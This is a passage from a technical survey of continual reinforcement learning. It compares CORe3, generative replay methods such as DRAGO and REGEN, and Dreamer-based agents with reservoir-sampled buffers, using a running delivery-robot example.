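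The positive backward transfer in three of the benchmarks partly reflects extra practice. The reward model lets the agent keep training on the first task's objectives during the other four tasks, so if it hasn't mastered them after 500,000 steps, it has another two million steps to improve.

Earlier training also helped with new tasks. One Ant task combined a direction the agent had already learned with a new one. At the start of that task, CORe3's front was better than the front a network trained from scratch reached by the end. Li and colleagues think the agent had learned general skills, such as how to control the robot's joints.

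### Where the 171 points come from

The paper's abstract reports that CORe3 "outperforms the best baseline by 171%". The best baseline is CLEAR, and the figure is a difference between two average gains over fine-tuning:

| Benchmark | CORe3's gain | CLEAR's gain | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit Tree | 6% | −15% | 21 |
| Grid | 354% | 321% | 33 |
| Ant | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| Hopper | 723% | 103% | 620 |
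| Average of all four | 293% | 122% | 171 |
| Average without Hopper | 150% | 128% | 22 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, CORe3's scaled hypervolume is 3.93 and CLEAR's is 2.22, so CORe3's is 77% higher, not 171%. Hopper accounts for about nine-tenths of the 171-percentage-point difference between the scores, and without Hopper the lead shrinks to 22 points. In Grid and Ant, the difference in hypervolume is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

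Hypervolume also makes gains look larger because it multiplies returns across objectives. If an agent's returns on five objectives, measured from the reference point, each rise by 50%, hypervolume rises by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. CORe3's eightfold improvement in Hopper could therefore come from returns about 1.5 times as high.

CLEAR's results in Hopper also varied widely, with a mean of 2.03 and a standard deviation of 3.49 over five runs. Hypervolume can't be negative, so one run must have scored between about 8 and 9, and the other four must have averaged roughly 0.5 or less. Replay therefore matched CORe3's average in one run and failed in the other four. CORe3 was much more reliable, with a mean of 8.23 and a standard deviation of 1.42, but this comparison covers only one environment and five seeds.

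On the other measures, CLEAR did well outside Hopper. It had lower sparsity than CORe3 in the other three benchmarks. In Grid it forgot slightly less (−0.14 against −0.17), although both figures vary by about 0.15 between runs. An engineer who can store old experience would lose little by using CLEAR in an environment like Grid or Ant.

### Why old experience may not teach compromise

Li and colleagues attribute CLEAR's weakness to a lack of stored examples of trading off objectives from different tasks. The robot's old records contain lane-keeping scores but no speed scores, and its new records contain the reverse, so no record contains both scores for the same manoeuvre.

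The problem grows with the number of objectives. Five objectives form ten pairs, but five tasks with two objectives each can reward at most five of those pairs together. The six nutrients of Fruit Tree Navigation form fifteen pairs, and again at most five are rewarded together. For the remaining pairs, the agent has to work out the trade-off without ever having seen both rewards at once.

A network with two heads could still learn the trade-off by learning lane-keeping values from the old records and speed values from the new ones, then adding them. But it needs records of the relevant manoeuvres, and the line close to the marking may hardly appear in either set, because neither objective favours it on its own. CORe3 fills in the missing scores and also collects new driving under mixed preferences, so it can score that line on both objectives.

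Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these two advantages. One could do so by using a reward model to fill in the missing scores in CLEAR's old records. If that closed the gap in Hopper, the missing scores caused it; otherwise, the agent needed the new experience. The close results in Grid and Ant suggest that the lack of joint rewards does less harm in some environments than in others.

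*PRISM* (2026) reports related experiments in which agents received one objective's reward only at the end of each episode, while the other rewards arrived as usual. Hypervolume fell by 20 to 40%, because the agents neglected the objective with the delayed reward in favor of the others. Training with a learned reward at every step recovered the lost trade-offs. A reward model can therefore get agents to pursue a neglected objective again, though this case was easier than a dead sensor, because the true reward still arrived at the end of each episode and could correct the model.

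### Learning the reward from video

CORe3 needs a period in which the environment supplies true rewards. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) instead learns rewards from videos of experts performing a task, without any record of the experts' actions or scores. Its model takes the first image of a video, the current image and an image of the goal, and estimates how much of the task is complete. If frame 0 is the start and frame 100 is the goal, the correct estimate at frame 40 is 0.4.

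The agent's reward is the discounted progress after a step minus the progress before it:

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(o_t) - \Phi(o_{t-1})$$

where Φ(o) is the estimated progress in image o. With γ = 0.99, moving from 0.4 to 0.5 earns 0.099 − 0.004, or 0.095, while standing still at 0.4 costs 0.004.

Tan and colleagues cite a theorem that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged, but the theorem applies when they are added to a true reward. When they are used alone, successive terms cancel, and the discounted total over an episode of T steps is γ^T Φ(o_T) − Φ(o_0). The agent is then rewarded for ending the episode near the goal, whatever happened on the way. This suits a task such as opening a door, but not lane-keeping, which has no final image to reach and must be maintained at every moment.

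An agent that explores will also reach states that no expert video contains, where the model may overestimate progress. Tan and colleagues therefore train the model to give estimates near zero, with high uncertainty, on the agent's own experience. Removing this correction substantially lowered performance.

In tests on a simulated robot arm, ProgAgent learned to press a button, open a door and close a window, one task after another. Its average success rate was 74.1%, compared with 24.9% for fine-tuning, 61.8% for replay of selected past experience and 73.1% for an agent that retrained on all past data. ProgAgent's 1-point lead over the retrained agent is smaller than the variation between runs.

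ProgAgent also replays stored experience from earlier tasks and penalises changes to important weights, and these two methods, rather than the learned reward, prevented forgetting. When Tan and colleagues removed both, the agent still learned the last task reasonably well, but its average performance across all the tasks fell sharply.

CORe3 works without either protection because, at every update, it uses its reward model to score new experience on the old objectives as well as the new ones. By contrast, ProgAgent uses its learned reward to guide practice on the current task and revisits old tasks only through stored experience. A good reward model therefore helps preserve an old skill only if the agent keeps training on the old rewards it predicts.

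### What later work has added

No independent replication of CORe3 appears to have been published. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) assess CORe3 against ten properties that they think a long-lived agent should have. They accept that the experiments show an agent adding new objectives while staying competent on old ones whose rewards are no longer available. But they note that CORe3 has to be told each time the task changes, that the environments restart after each episode, and that the networks grow with every new objective.

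The growth is probably the smallest of these problems, because each new objective adds only a small head to each network. The need for announcements is more serious for the delivery robot. If its sensor failed gradually and reported zeros, CORe3 would treat those zeros as true rewards, keep them instead of its predictions and train the reward model on them.

Meinert and colleagues also point out that CORe3 has been tested only with weighted sums, and many preferences don't fit that form. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a commuter who wants a minimum level of both speed and comfort every day. A car that maximised speed for half the year and comfort for the other half would have good averages, but no day would meet both minimums.

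Their paper, presented at the AAMAS conference, studies a different continual problem. The objectives stay the same and their rewards are always available, but the user's *utility function*, which turns the returns into a single score, keeps changing. They divide the range of possible returns into a grid, calculate the average utility in each cell and use these averages to scale the weights of the policy network. The policy then uses similar parts of the network for similar preferences, and the network never grows.

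The grid quickly gets coarser as objectives are added. A layer with 64 × 64 weights has room for 4,096 cells, which allows 64 divisions per objective when there are two objectives but only four when there are six. In an environment with three objectives, where an agent collects shapes in four rooms, the method raised average utility on unseen preferences from 0.51 to 0.77 by the end of training. In Fruit Tree Navigation, which has six objectives, it made no difference (0.27 in both cases).

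Deschamps and colleagues cite CORe3 but don't test it, so their scores can't be compared with those of Li and colleagues. Their Fruit Tree results are still a reason to be careful with forgetting scores in that environment. Every agent they tested settled on a good result for the first preference and stayed there as preferences changed. Backward transfer was almost exactly zero only because the agents had stopped adapting. CLEAR had a backward transfer of 0.00 and a lower hypervolume than fine-tuning in the same environment, possibly for a similar reason.

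An agent with missing rewards and a non-linear utility would have to predict those rewards during training, as CORe3 does. As Vamplew and Foale showed, it might also need the predictions after training, to track what it had already earned in the current episode.

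## Generating past experience when the data are gone

Suppose the owners move the robot for a year to a warehouse without lanes, where it can't practise lane-keeping with CORe3, and a privacy rule makes them delete every street image it recorded. The engineers still have their lane-keeping reward model, but no street scenes for it to score. *Generative replay*, the later form of pseudo-rehearsal, supplies scenes from a trained generator.

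### A generator and an older network

Shin, Lee and colleagues developed the method for image classifiers in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017). They paired a generator with a *solver*, the network that classifies the images. Their generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network turns random numbers into images, a second learns to distinguish these from real images, and the first learns to produce images that the second classifies as real.

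Before a new task begins, the method freezes a copy of both networks. The old generator produces images, the old solver labels them, and the new solver trains on these pairs together with the new data:

$$L = r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new data}}\big[\ell(S(x),\, y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim G_{\text{old}}}\big[\ell(S(x'),\, S_{\text{old}}(x'))\big]$$

Here S is the new solver, ℓ is the error on one example, and r is the weight on the new task. A new generator trains on the same mixture of images, so it can produce old and new ones when the next task arrives.

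In one test, Shin and colleagues trained a chain of five solvers to recognize handwritten digits. Only the first trained on real data, and each of the others trained entirely on images and labels generated by its predecessor. Accuracy fell from 98.81% to 98.56%. In another test, each task scrambled the pixels differently. Training on generated images preserved almost all of the accuracy on earlier tasks, while pseudo-rehearsal with random noise did nothing to prevent forgetting.

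Shin and colleagues argue that with a perfect generator, replaying generated data in place of past data is equivalent to training on all the real data at once. The equivalence also requires correct labels from the old solver.

### The target decides what the agent remembers

A picture of a digit has one correct label, but a robot's state can have several kinds of target. Suppose the generator produces a camera image of a tight bend. The engineers could use any of four older networks to label it:

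| Older network | Its output for the bend | What training on it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Steer 5° to the left | How to act, with little about how good other actions were |
| Value network | A return of 9.9 for steering left, 7.2 for going straight | How good each action is in the long run |
| World model | The camera image a moment later | How the robot and the road behave |
| Reward model | 1 | What earned reward |

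A robot that rehearses only next images may still steer out of its lane, even if it predicts perfectly how it would leave it. Rehearsing rewards, as in CORe3, helps only if the robot keeps training on them. Rehearsing actions preserves the steering directly, but the robot then finds it as hard to compromise between lane-keeping and speed as it would with a frozen policy.

### Rehearsing values in Atari games

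Atkinson and colleagues applied generative replay to DQNs, with value estimates as the targets. Their system learns each new game in three steps:

1. A new DQN learns the game by ordinary reinforcement learning, with its own replay buffer.
2. A long-term DQN trains to match the new DQN's value estimates on real states from that buffer. It also trains to keep its own earlier estimates on states that a GAN generates from older games.
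3. A new GAN trains on real states from the current game and on the old GAN's states. After T games, real states make up a share of 1/T, which gives every game equal weight.

The system then clears the buffer. It needs no rewards from the old games, because the value estimates already summarise them. The separate DQN in step 1 also matters, because its value estimates keep changing while it learns. When one network had to match these changing estimates and rehearse at the same time, it scored 33 on Boxing instead of 82.

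The agents learned Road Runner, then Boxing, then James Bond. Their average final scores over three runs were:

| Method | Road Runner | Boxing | James Bond | Long-term storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal | 0 | −13 | 619 | 0.007 GB |
| EWC | 581 | −2 | 162 | 0.042 GB |
| Generated states | 22,042 | 82 | 468 | 0.023 GB |
| Real states, compressed to similar storage | 16,348 | 80 | 511 | 0.024 GB |
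| Real states, without the storage limit | 26,486 | 85 | 548 | 7.063 GB |
| A separate DQN for each game | 29,463 | 88 | 645 | – |

Generated states preserved most of each skill with about 1/300 of the storage that real states needed. EWC performed poorly partly because of the set-up. It did about as well as generative replay when the agents had to retain only a policy, and for a shorter time.

Atkinson and colleagues also used the generated states to teach a new DQN, with an expert DQN supplying the values. When the GAN had learned only Road Runner, the student scored 15,343, compared with 27,133 with real states. When the GAN had learned all three games, the student scored 747, compared with 23,660. The generated states were good enough to maintain a skill but far too poor to rebuild it. The delivery robot's engineers should therefore start rehearsing before lane-keeping collapses, because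 they may not be able to restore it afterwards.

In a longer sequence of six games, with one run per method, the agent that rehearsed values on generated states gradually lost its older skills. An agent that rehearsed values on real states did not, which suggests the GAN was the weak part. An agent that rehearsed only its policy on generated states forgot much less. Small errors that ruin value estimates may have little effect on action choices, but as Atkinson and colleagues note, a policy alone does not provide the expected returns that an agent needs to resume learning a game.

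### Generating sequences with rewards

A GAN that generates isolated states can't supply the connected sequences that many reinforcement learning algorithms use. *Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal* (Ketz, Kolouri and Pilly, 2019) uses a world model to generate its own rehearsal data. The procedure starts from a random point in a compressed image space and a random action. A frozen world model predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends, then a frozen policy chooses the next action, and these two steps repeat.

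The new world model trains on equal numbers of imagined and real rollouts. The new policy trains to match the old policy's action probabilities. The imagined rollouts thus rehearse dynamics and rewards in the world model and actions in the policy.

Ketz and colleagues tested rehearsal on three Atari games in ten random training orders. It reduced the world model's errors on all three games, which is good evidence that it preserved knowledge of their dynamics. The evidence that it preserved competence is rather weak, because the policy clearly benefited only in River Raid. In Tutankham, the agents generally earned no reward with or without rehearsal. In Crazy Climber, rehearsal made no significant difference, possibly because the agent could relearn the game each time it returned.

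Ketz and colleagues also avoided part of the problem by training the image-compression network on all the games in advance. In a further test with six games, error tended to increase more for games that appeared less often in the imagined rollouts. The model gets no label for the current game, so the method has no direct way to balance the games.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Experience Replay for Continual Visual Control and Forecasting*, instead start each rollout from a realistic first camera image of an old task, generated by a network. A frozen world model and a frozen actor then produce the images, actions and rewards that follow. The new world model trains on these sequences, and the new actor and critic practise the old task using the predicted rewards. This is close to what the delivery robot needs in the warehouse, since models supply both the street images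 and the lane-keeping scores.

In the first benchmark, a simulated robot had to walk on level ground, then uphill, then downhill, and finally with one foot disabled. Without replay, its average return over the four tasks was 450. Replay alone raised this only to 525, because the old actor behaves much the same way every time. With the lane-following robot, nearly every imagined scene would show it in the middle of its lane with a reward of 1. The reward model could then learn to output 1 for everything, including a robot on the pavement, and the critic would overestimate the robot's returns.

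Zhang and colleagues added three corrections:

- The actor takes a random action a fifth of the time, which raised the average return to 616.
- The system pairs images with actions from other moments, and the old world model predicts the rewards for these unusual combinations. This raised the return to 788.
- The old critic sets an upper limit on the new critic's targets, which raised it to 812.

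For comparison, an agent trained on all four tasks together scored 846, and agents trained on one task each averaged 741. The results were much weaker on four robot-arm tasks. The method averaged 1,149 there, well above the 451 of an agent without replay, but joint training reached 2,412 and separate agents 2,060. Some of the data also remained, because Zhang and colleagues kept 200 real images per task to train the first-image generator.

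### DRAGO: rehearsing the dynamics

*Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents DRAGO, a method that rehearses only next states. DRAGO assumes that the environment works the same way in every task, while the rewards change and each task leads the agent to a different region. The agent knows when the task changes but can't keep its old data.

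DRAGO builds on TD-MPC, an agent that simulates many possible action sequences in its world model, estimates their returns, and carries out the first action of the best one. During each new task, DRAGO does the following:

1. It keeps a frozen copy of the world model and the generator from the end of the previous task. One copy covers all earlier tasks.
2. The old generator produces a state ŝ and an action â. It has to generate both, because a random action might never occur in meaningful behaviour.
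3. The frozen world model predicts the state that would follow.
4. The new world model trains on real experience and on these generated examples.
5. A new generator trains on real state-action pairs from the current task, mixed with pairs from the old generator.
6. A second policy explores the environment for places that the old world model knew well.

The generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress inputs into short codes and to reconstruct the inputs from those codes. Decoding a random code gives a new, artificial example.

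The loss in step 4 is

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\lVert s' - T(s,a)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\lVert T_{\text{old}}(\hat s,\hat a) - T(\hat s,\hat a)\rVert^2$$

where T is the new world model, T_old is the frozen one, and λ sets the weight of rehearsal. The first term teaches the robot how it moves in the warehouse. The second penalises any change in its predictions about streets. DRAGO applies the second term only every 10 or 20 steps, to limit the harm from inaccurate generated examples.

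The policy in step 6, which Sun and colleagues call the reviewer, earns a bonus instead of the task's reward. Let e_old and e_new be the errors of the old and new world models on the step the agent has just taken. The published formula simplifies to

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \frac{1}{1+e_{\text{old}}} - \frac{\alpha}{1+e_{\text{new}}}$$

With α = 0.5, as in the experiments, a place that the old model predicts well (e_old = 0.1) and the new model has forgotten (e_new = 1) gets a bonus of 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66. The bonus is 0.45 if both models predict the place well, with errors of 0.1, and 0.13 if both predict it badly, with errors of 3. The bonus therefore steers the reviewer toward places that the new model is forgetting, and the real experience the reviewer collects there also trains the world model.

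The reviewer can also find connections missing from the generated states. For example, a generator can reproduce two rooms from earlier tasks but not the doorway between them. However, the reviewer can only revisit places it can reach. The warehouse robot, for instance, can't drive to the street.

When Sun and colleagues gave the bonus to the main policy instead of a separate one, the agent's return fell from 653 to 583 on running, from 587 to 404 on jumping and from 624 to 331 on running backwards. The bonus distracted the agent from its task, and more so as the number of familiar places grew.

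### Transfer without retained competence

In a grid of four rooms, with one task per room, DRAGO's world model stayed accurate in most of the rooms it had learned. Without protection, the model was accurate only around the current task. To test whether this knowledge was useful, Sun and colleagues gave agents new tasks that combined earlier ones and allowed them 20 episodes of training. The average returns on two simulated robots, Cheetah and Walker, were:

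| New task | DRAGO | EWC | TD-MPC, no protection | TD-MPC from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah: from jumping to running | 107 | 55 | 94 | 27 |
| Cheetah: jump while running | 249 | 157 | 129 | 183 |
| Cheetah: from jumping to running backwards | 332 | 30 | 74 | 45 |
| Cheetah: jump while running backwards | 147 | 118 | 141 | 130 |
| Walker: from walking to running | 332 | 287 | 229 | 52 |
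| Walker: from running to running backwards | 146 | 150 | 129 | 60 |
| Walker: from running backwards to running | 230 | 254 | 241 | 41 |
| Walker: from standing to running | 266 | 177 | 183 | 64 |

DRAGO did best on six of the eight tasks. It lost to EWC on two Walker tasks, and the unprotected agent also beat it on one of these. On Cheetah, two of its wins are by margins smaller than the variation between runs. Its largest lead, in switching from jumping to running backwards, is unlikely to be due to chance.

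However, these scores measure how well the agent learns a new task when that task's rewards are available. At the start of every task, DRAGO resets the reward model, the value network and the policy to random weights. Only the world model and the generator carry over, so the agent has no old policy to evaluate.

Sun and colleagues also returned an agent to tasks it had already learned, loading only its world model and training the agent for 40,000 steps. Walker scored 371 on running, 741 on walking and 871 on standing with DRAGO's world model, compared with 301, 686 and 464 with an unprotected one. Retained dynamics made relearning faster, but the agent still used the true rewards. If the delivery robot returned to the street with a dead lane sensor, it could predict how it moves but would have no record of the lane-keeping objective.

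In the task of switching from jumping to running, performance improved further when the agent also loaded the discarded reward model, value network and policy for running. Sun and colleagues left this out of DRAGO because it requires knowing in advance that the old and new rewards are similar. That objection doesn't apply to an objective whose reward is merely no longer available.

### A robot that generates its own demonstrations

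In *imitation learning*, an agent learns to copy demonstrated actions and needs no rewards. In *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*, Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026) use a network that can generate its own demonstrations of old tasks. This *world action model* takes a camera image and a written instruction, and predicts the robot's next 16 actions, the image that should follow them, and how close the task is to completion.

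The REGEN method starts with a real image from the new task but supplies the instruction for an old one, such as putting a bowl on the stove. After a short run of real images, the model receives its own predicted images as input. Generation stops when the predicted progress stays above 0.99 for three steps and reaches 1 at least once. The robot then trains on ten generated demonstrations per old task, together with human demonstrations of the new task. The training targets are actions, so REGEN rehearses behaviour directly.

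Govind and colleagues tested it in LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark. For each of three sets of ten tasks, the robot learned six tasks together and then four more in turn. Forgetting here is the average percentage of a task's original success rate that the robot lost during later training:

| What the robot rehearsed | Objects | Goals | Layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fine-tuning) | 82.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
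| Nothing (EWC) | 87.5 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Generated demonstrations (REGEN) | 26.1 | 44.9 | 17.6 |
| Old policies' behaviour in the simulator | 3.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Stored human demonstrations | 4.8 | 7.2 | −0.3 |

REGEN cut forgetting by more than half in every set, though elsewhere in the paper Govind and colleagues give the reduction for the goals set as 38.7%. For the layouts set, the researchers started the model from the old tasks' object arrangements, because it can't generate a demonstration with an object that is missing from the starting scene. For the same reason, a warehouse image is a poor starting point for practising lane-keeping.

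On a real robot arm with three pick-and-place tasks, forgetting fell from 96.3% to 60.5%. The average score on new tasks also rose from 50 to 80 out of 100, perhaps because generated practice made up for having few demonstrations. Each test had only ten trials.

In the fourth row of the table, the demonstrations also came from trained policies, but the simulator produced the images, and forgetting was far lower. So REGEN's main weakness is its generated experience, more than its lack of human demonstrations. After the first new task, 83% of the generated sequences appeared to end in success, but only 42% succeeded when the researchers carried out the same actions in the simulator. The model often generated convincing images of a finished task with actions that would not finish it, and the robot then practised those actions.

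### Diffusion models as generators

Better generators might close this gap. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a realistic sample remains. *Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning via Diffusion-based Dual Generative Replay* (2024) uses diffusion models to replay old tasks for agents that learn from fixed recordings. Its rationale is that only the generator's quality limits this kind of rehearsal, but an agent also needs suitable targets, as DRAGO's missing reward model shows.

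Sequences of behaviour are harder to replay than sets of pictures. A classifier loses little accuracy if it gets a few unusual pictures wrong, but, as *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) points out, every step of a behaviour needs enough replay. For example, a robot that has forgotten how to cross one junction can't deliver any parcels beyond it.

Generators that build a sequence step by step also carry each error into the next prediction. *t-DGR* (Yue, Liu and Stone, 2024) avoids this by giving the generator a time step and having it produce the experience for that moment directly. The robot can then practise the fiftieth second of a delivery without generating the first forty-nine. It achieved the best average success rate among continual learning methods on the Continual World benchmarks.

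Diffusion models add another source of error because they need many steps to produce an image. *Trajectory Replay* (2026) notes that errors build up along this path from noise to sample and then harm later training. It trains the new generator on the old one's movements along this path, which also takes less computation. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a related problem, in which the noise-removal process drifts as the generator learns new tasks. It uses generative distillation, which makes the new generator match the old one at every noise-removal step.

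### Copies of copies

Even a generator that produces each sample in one step can deteriorate over a series of tasks, because each new generator learns about old tasks from its predecessor's output. Rare situations are especially vulnerable. Suppose tight bends made up 5% of the robot's real street experience, and each generator produces them 20% less often than they occur in its training data. The first generator, which learned from real streets, produces them 4% of the time, and the second produces them 3.2% of the time. By the tenth, the share is about 0.5%, so the robot hardly practises tight bends.

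Now suppose the engineers had been allowed to keep some real street images, and a fraction m of the street images in each later generator's training data is real. If p_k is the share of tight bends that generator k produces, then

$$p_{k+1} = 0.8\,\big[\,m \times 5\% + (1-m)\,p_k\,\big]$$

| Real share of street data (m) | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 5 | Generator 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
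| 0 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 3.3% |

Without real data, the share of bends shrinks towards zero. With 20% real data, it levels off at about 2.2%. The bias remains, but it doesn't compound, because every generator is trained partly on data with the original share of bends.

The 20% loss per generator is an assumption, and the real figure varies widely. The digit classifiers of Shin and colleagues lost a quarter of a percentage point over four rounds of copying. In the three-game test of Atkinson and colleagues, generated states fell furthest behind real ones on Road Runner, the oldest game, whose states had been copied the most times. REGEN's images became blurrier at each stage, and forgetting increased as their quality fell.

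Sun and colleagues expect DRAGO's generator to become "blurry" too as tasks accumulate, although they didn't see this in their short sequences. They suggest mixing in real data, including what the reviewer collects. In the published algorithm, the generator's real data come only from the main policy, which is unlikely to revisit old places. No number of added warehouse images would increase the share of tight bends. If the privacy rule allows the engineers to keep even a few hundred street images, they should include plenty of bends.

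## Rehearsing inside a world model built on stored experience

Suppose instead that the privacy rule lets the engineers keep some of the robot's street recordings, with the lane-keeping score for each step. The robot still works in a warehouse without lanes. Replaying the recordings would teach it only about the manoeuvres they contain. If the engineers train a world model on the recordings, the robot can use the model to try other manoeuvres from the same places and get a predicted lane-keeping score for each.

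### How a Dreamer-type agent learns

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn in this way. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* describes the loop for DreamerV2:

1. Train the world model on sequences of real experience from a replay buffer.
2. Freeze the world model, and train an actor and a critic on imagined rollouts inside it.
3. Act in the real environment with the updated policy, and add the new experience to the buffer.

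The world model compresses each situation into a *latent state* with two parts. One part, h, is the memory of a recurrent network, which updates it at every step:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{GRU}(h_t, z_t, a_t)$$

The other part, z, describes the current image. In DreamerV3 it consists of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values. When the model trains on real sequences, an encoder computes z from the image and h. An imagined rollout has no images, so another network predicts z from h alone. Other output heads reconstruct the image and predict the reward from h and z.

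The actor and critic receive only latent states and train entirely on imagined rollouts, so a real reward can influence the actor only by first training the reward head.

### Practising on streets the robot no longer visits

Dreamer gets the starting point for each imagined rollout by encoding a sequence from the buffer. If the sequence comes from a street, the rollout continues along that street. The reward head has trained on the stored lane-keeping scores, so it predicts lane-keeping rewards there.

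Suppose a recording shows the robot drifting towards the lane marking. In one rollout, the actor steers back and the model predicts rewards of 1, 1 and 1. The critic estimates a return of 10 from the state that follows. With γ = 0.9, the imagined return is

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 \times 10 = 10$$

In another rollout from the same point, the actor drives straight on. The predicted rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the critic estimates zero reward afterwards, so the return is 1. If the critic's estimate for the starting point was 7, the return was 3 above the estimate for steering back and 6 below it for driving on. Training then makes steering back more likely, although the robot never left the warehouse and no sensor measured a reward for either manoeuvre.

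The method of Zhang and colleagues rehearses similarly, but it needs a generator for the first image of each rollout, and it gets its rewards for old tasks from an older model. Here the recordings supply both the first images and the rewards. Each time the world model trains on an old sequence, the true score corrects the reward head. The robot no longer receives the old reward, but it can keep learning from the recorded values as long as they stay in the buffer.

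### Which recordings to keep

DreamerV2's standard buffer discards its oldest experience first. *The Effectiveness of World Models* reports a test of this set-up in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent sees only the squares near it. The agent trained for 750,000 steps on each of three tasks in turn: unlocking a door with a key, finding its way through gaps in walls, and crossing a field of lava. DreamerV2's final score averaged 0.72 out of 1. It forgot some of the door task, but its average score over the three tasks did not fall after training. CLEAR scored 0.03 with the same amount of experience and 0.64 with ten times as much.

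This was an easy test of memory, however, because the buffer could hold 2 million of the run's 2.25 million steps.

The researchers then used four harder tasks from MiniHack, which is based on the computer game NetHack. In some, the agent must push rocks into a river to cross it. Each task lasted a million steps, but the buffer held only a million in total. DreamerV2 again forgot some of what it had learned on the first tasks. The best remedy was *reservoir sampling*, and the researchers named the combination Continual-Dreamer.

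Reservoir sampling keeps a random selection of everything the agent has experienced. If the buffer has room for n episodes, the agent stores episode number t with probability n/t (or always, while there is still room) and deletes a random old episode to make space. Every episode so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. Suppose that chance is n/t after t episodes. An old episode survives the next one unless the agent stores the new episode and picks that old one to delete, so its chance becomes

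$$\frac{n}{t}\left(1 - \frac{n}{t+1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{n}{t+1}$$

which is also the new episode's chance. The agent does not have to know when one task ends and the next begins.

Making the ordinary buffer larger also reduced forgetting, but the agent then failed to learn the hardest tasks. In a sequence of eight MiniHack tasks, CLEAR remembered the earliest ones better than any version of DreamerV2, but struggled to learn the last four.

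Because reservoir sampling treats all episodes alike, a long task leaves little room in the buffer for a short one. The researchers trained an agent for 400,000 steps on a room task and then for 2.4 million on a river task, using a buffer that held 400,000 steps. If episodes are equally long, the first task's expected share of the buffer is 0.4/2.8, or about 14%. The agent lost the first skill, much as it did with an ordinary buffer. A rule that favours episodes unlike those already in the buffer kept a few from the first task, but too few to prevent forgetting.

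The delivery robot would have the same problem after three months on the street and a year and a half in the warehouse. Its engineers know which recordings have lane-keeping scores, so they could reserve part of the buffer for those recordings.

### Two buffers in the same memory

In *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo (2024) split DreamerV3's buffer into two halves, one holding the most recent experience and the other a reservoir sample of the whole run. On four Atari games, their agent, WMAR, had a forgetting score of 0.071, compared with 0.665 for DreamerV3 with the same amount of memory.

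By the end of that run, only 12.5% of the training samples came from the first game, but WMAR kept much of its skill at the early games. In Continual-Dreamer's failed test, the first task's expected share was slightly larger. So a small share doesn't always cause forgetting, and how much old experience an agent needs probably depends on the task.

*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to six Atari games, with more baselines. Each of ARROW's two buffers holds 2¹⁸ observations, about 262,000. The agent cuts experience into chunks of 512 steps so that a few long episodes can't fill a buffer, and the long-term buffer holds 512 of these chunks. The agent gives each chunk a random number and keeps those with the highest numbers, which is another way to do reservoir sampling.

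Each game supplies about 1.47 million observations. After six games, the long-term buffer holds about 85 chunks per game, or 3% of each game's observations. Training batches draw equally on both buffers, so each of the five earlier games contributes about one-twelfth of the samples, and the current game contributes the remaining seven-twelfths. DreamerV3 had a single buffer of the same total size, 2¹⁹ observations, so about a third of the way through each new game it had discarded all its experience from the previous one.

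The third agent, TES-SAC, was *model-free*, meaning it learned directly from stored experience without a world model. It also had a single buffer of 2¹⁹ observations. None of the agents was told which game it was playing.

Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the level ARROW reaches when it trains on one game alone. *Forward transfer* compares the average score during training on each new game with the average when learning that game alone, so a negative value means slower learning. The table gives medians over five seeds:

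| Order of games | Measure | ARROW | DreamerV3 | TES-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Forgetting (lower is better) | 0.115 | 2.263 | 0.192 |
| | Final average score | 0.553 | −0.029 | −0.010 |
| | Forward transfer | −0.190 | 0.612 | −0.273 |
| Reversed | Forgetting (lower is better) | 0.264 | 0.893 | 0.217 |
| | Final average score | 0.811 | 0.012 | −0.014 |
| | Forward transfer | −0.092 | −0.299 | −0.314 |

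In the default order, DreamerV3 forgot nearly twenty times as much as ARROW, partly because it had reached such high scores before forgetting. Its forgetting score of 2.263 is averaged over six games, including the last, so the average loss on the other five was about 2.7. That is far more than the full score of an agent trained on one game. Alyahya and colleagues note that DreamerV3 scored unusually high in Frostbite, which they can't yet explain. In the reversed order, DreamerV3 forgot only about three times as much as ARROW.

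The final scores are better evidence. In both orders DreamerV3 ended at about the level of random play, while ARROW kept more than half of the single-game level.

TES-SAC shows why forgetting scores need this check. It forgot little in both orders, and slightly less than ARROW in the reversed order, but its median score in the default order never rose above 0.16, so it had almost nothing to forget.

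ARROW also learned new games more slowly than DreamerV3 in the default order, because some of the samples in every update come from old games. As the long-term buffer's share of the memory rose from 25% to 50% to 75%, forgetting fell from 0.341 to 0.115 to 0.019, and forward transfer fell from −0.087 to −0.190 to −0.470. But in the reversed order, DreamerV3 learned more slowly than ARROW. DreamerV3's advantage in the default order may come largely from Frostbite, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

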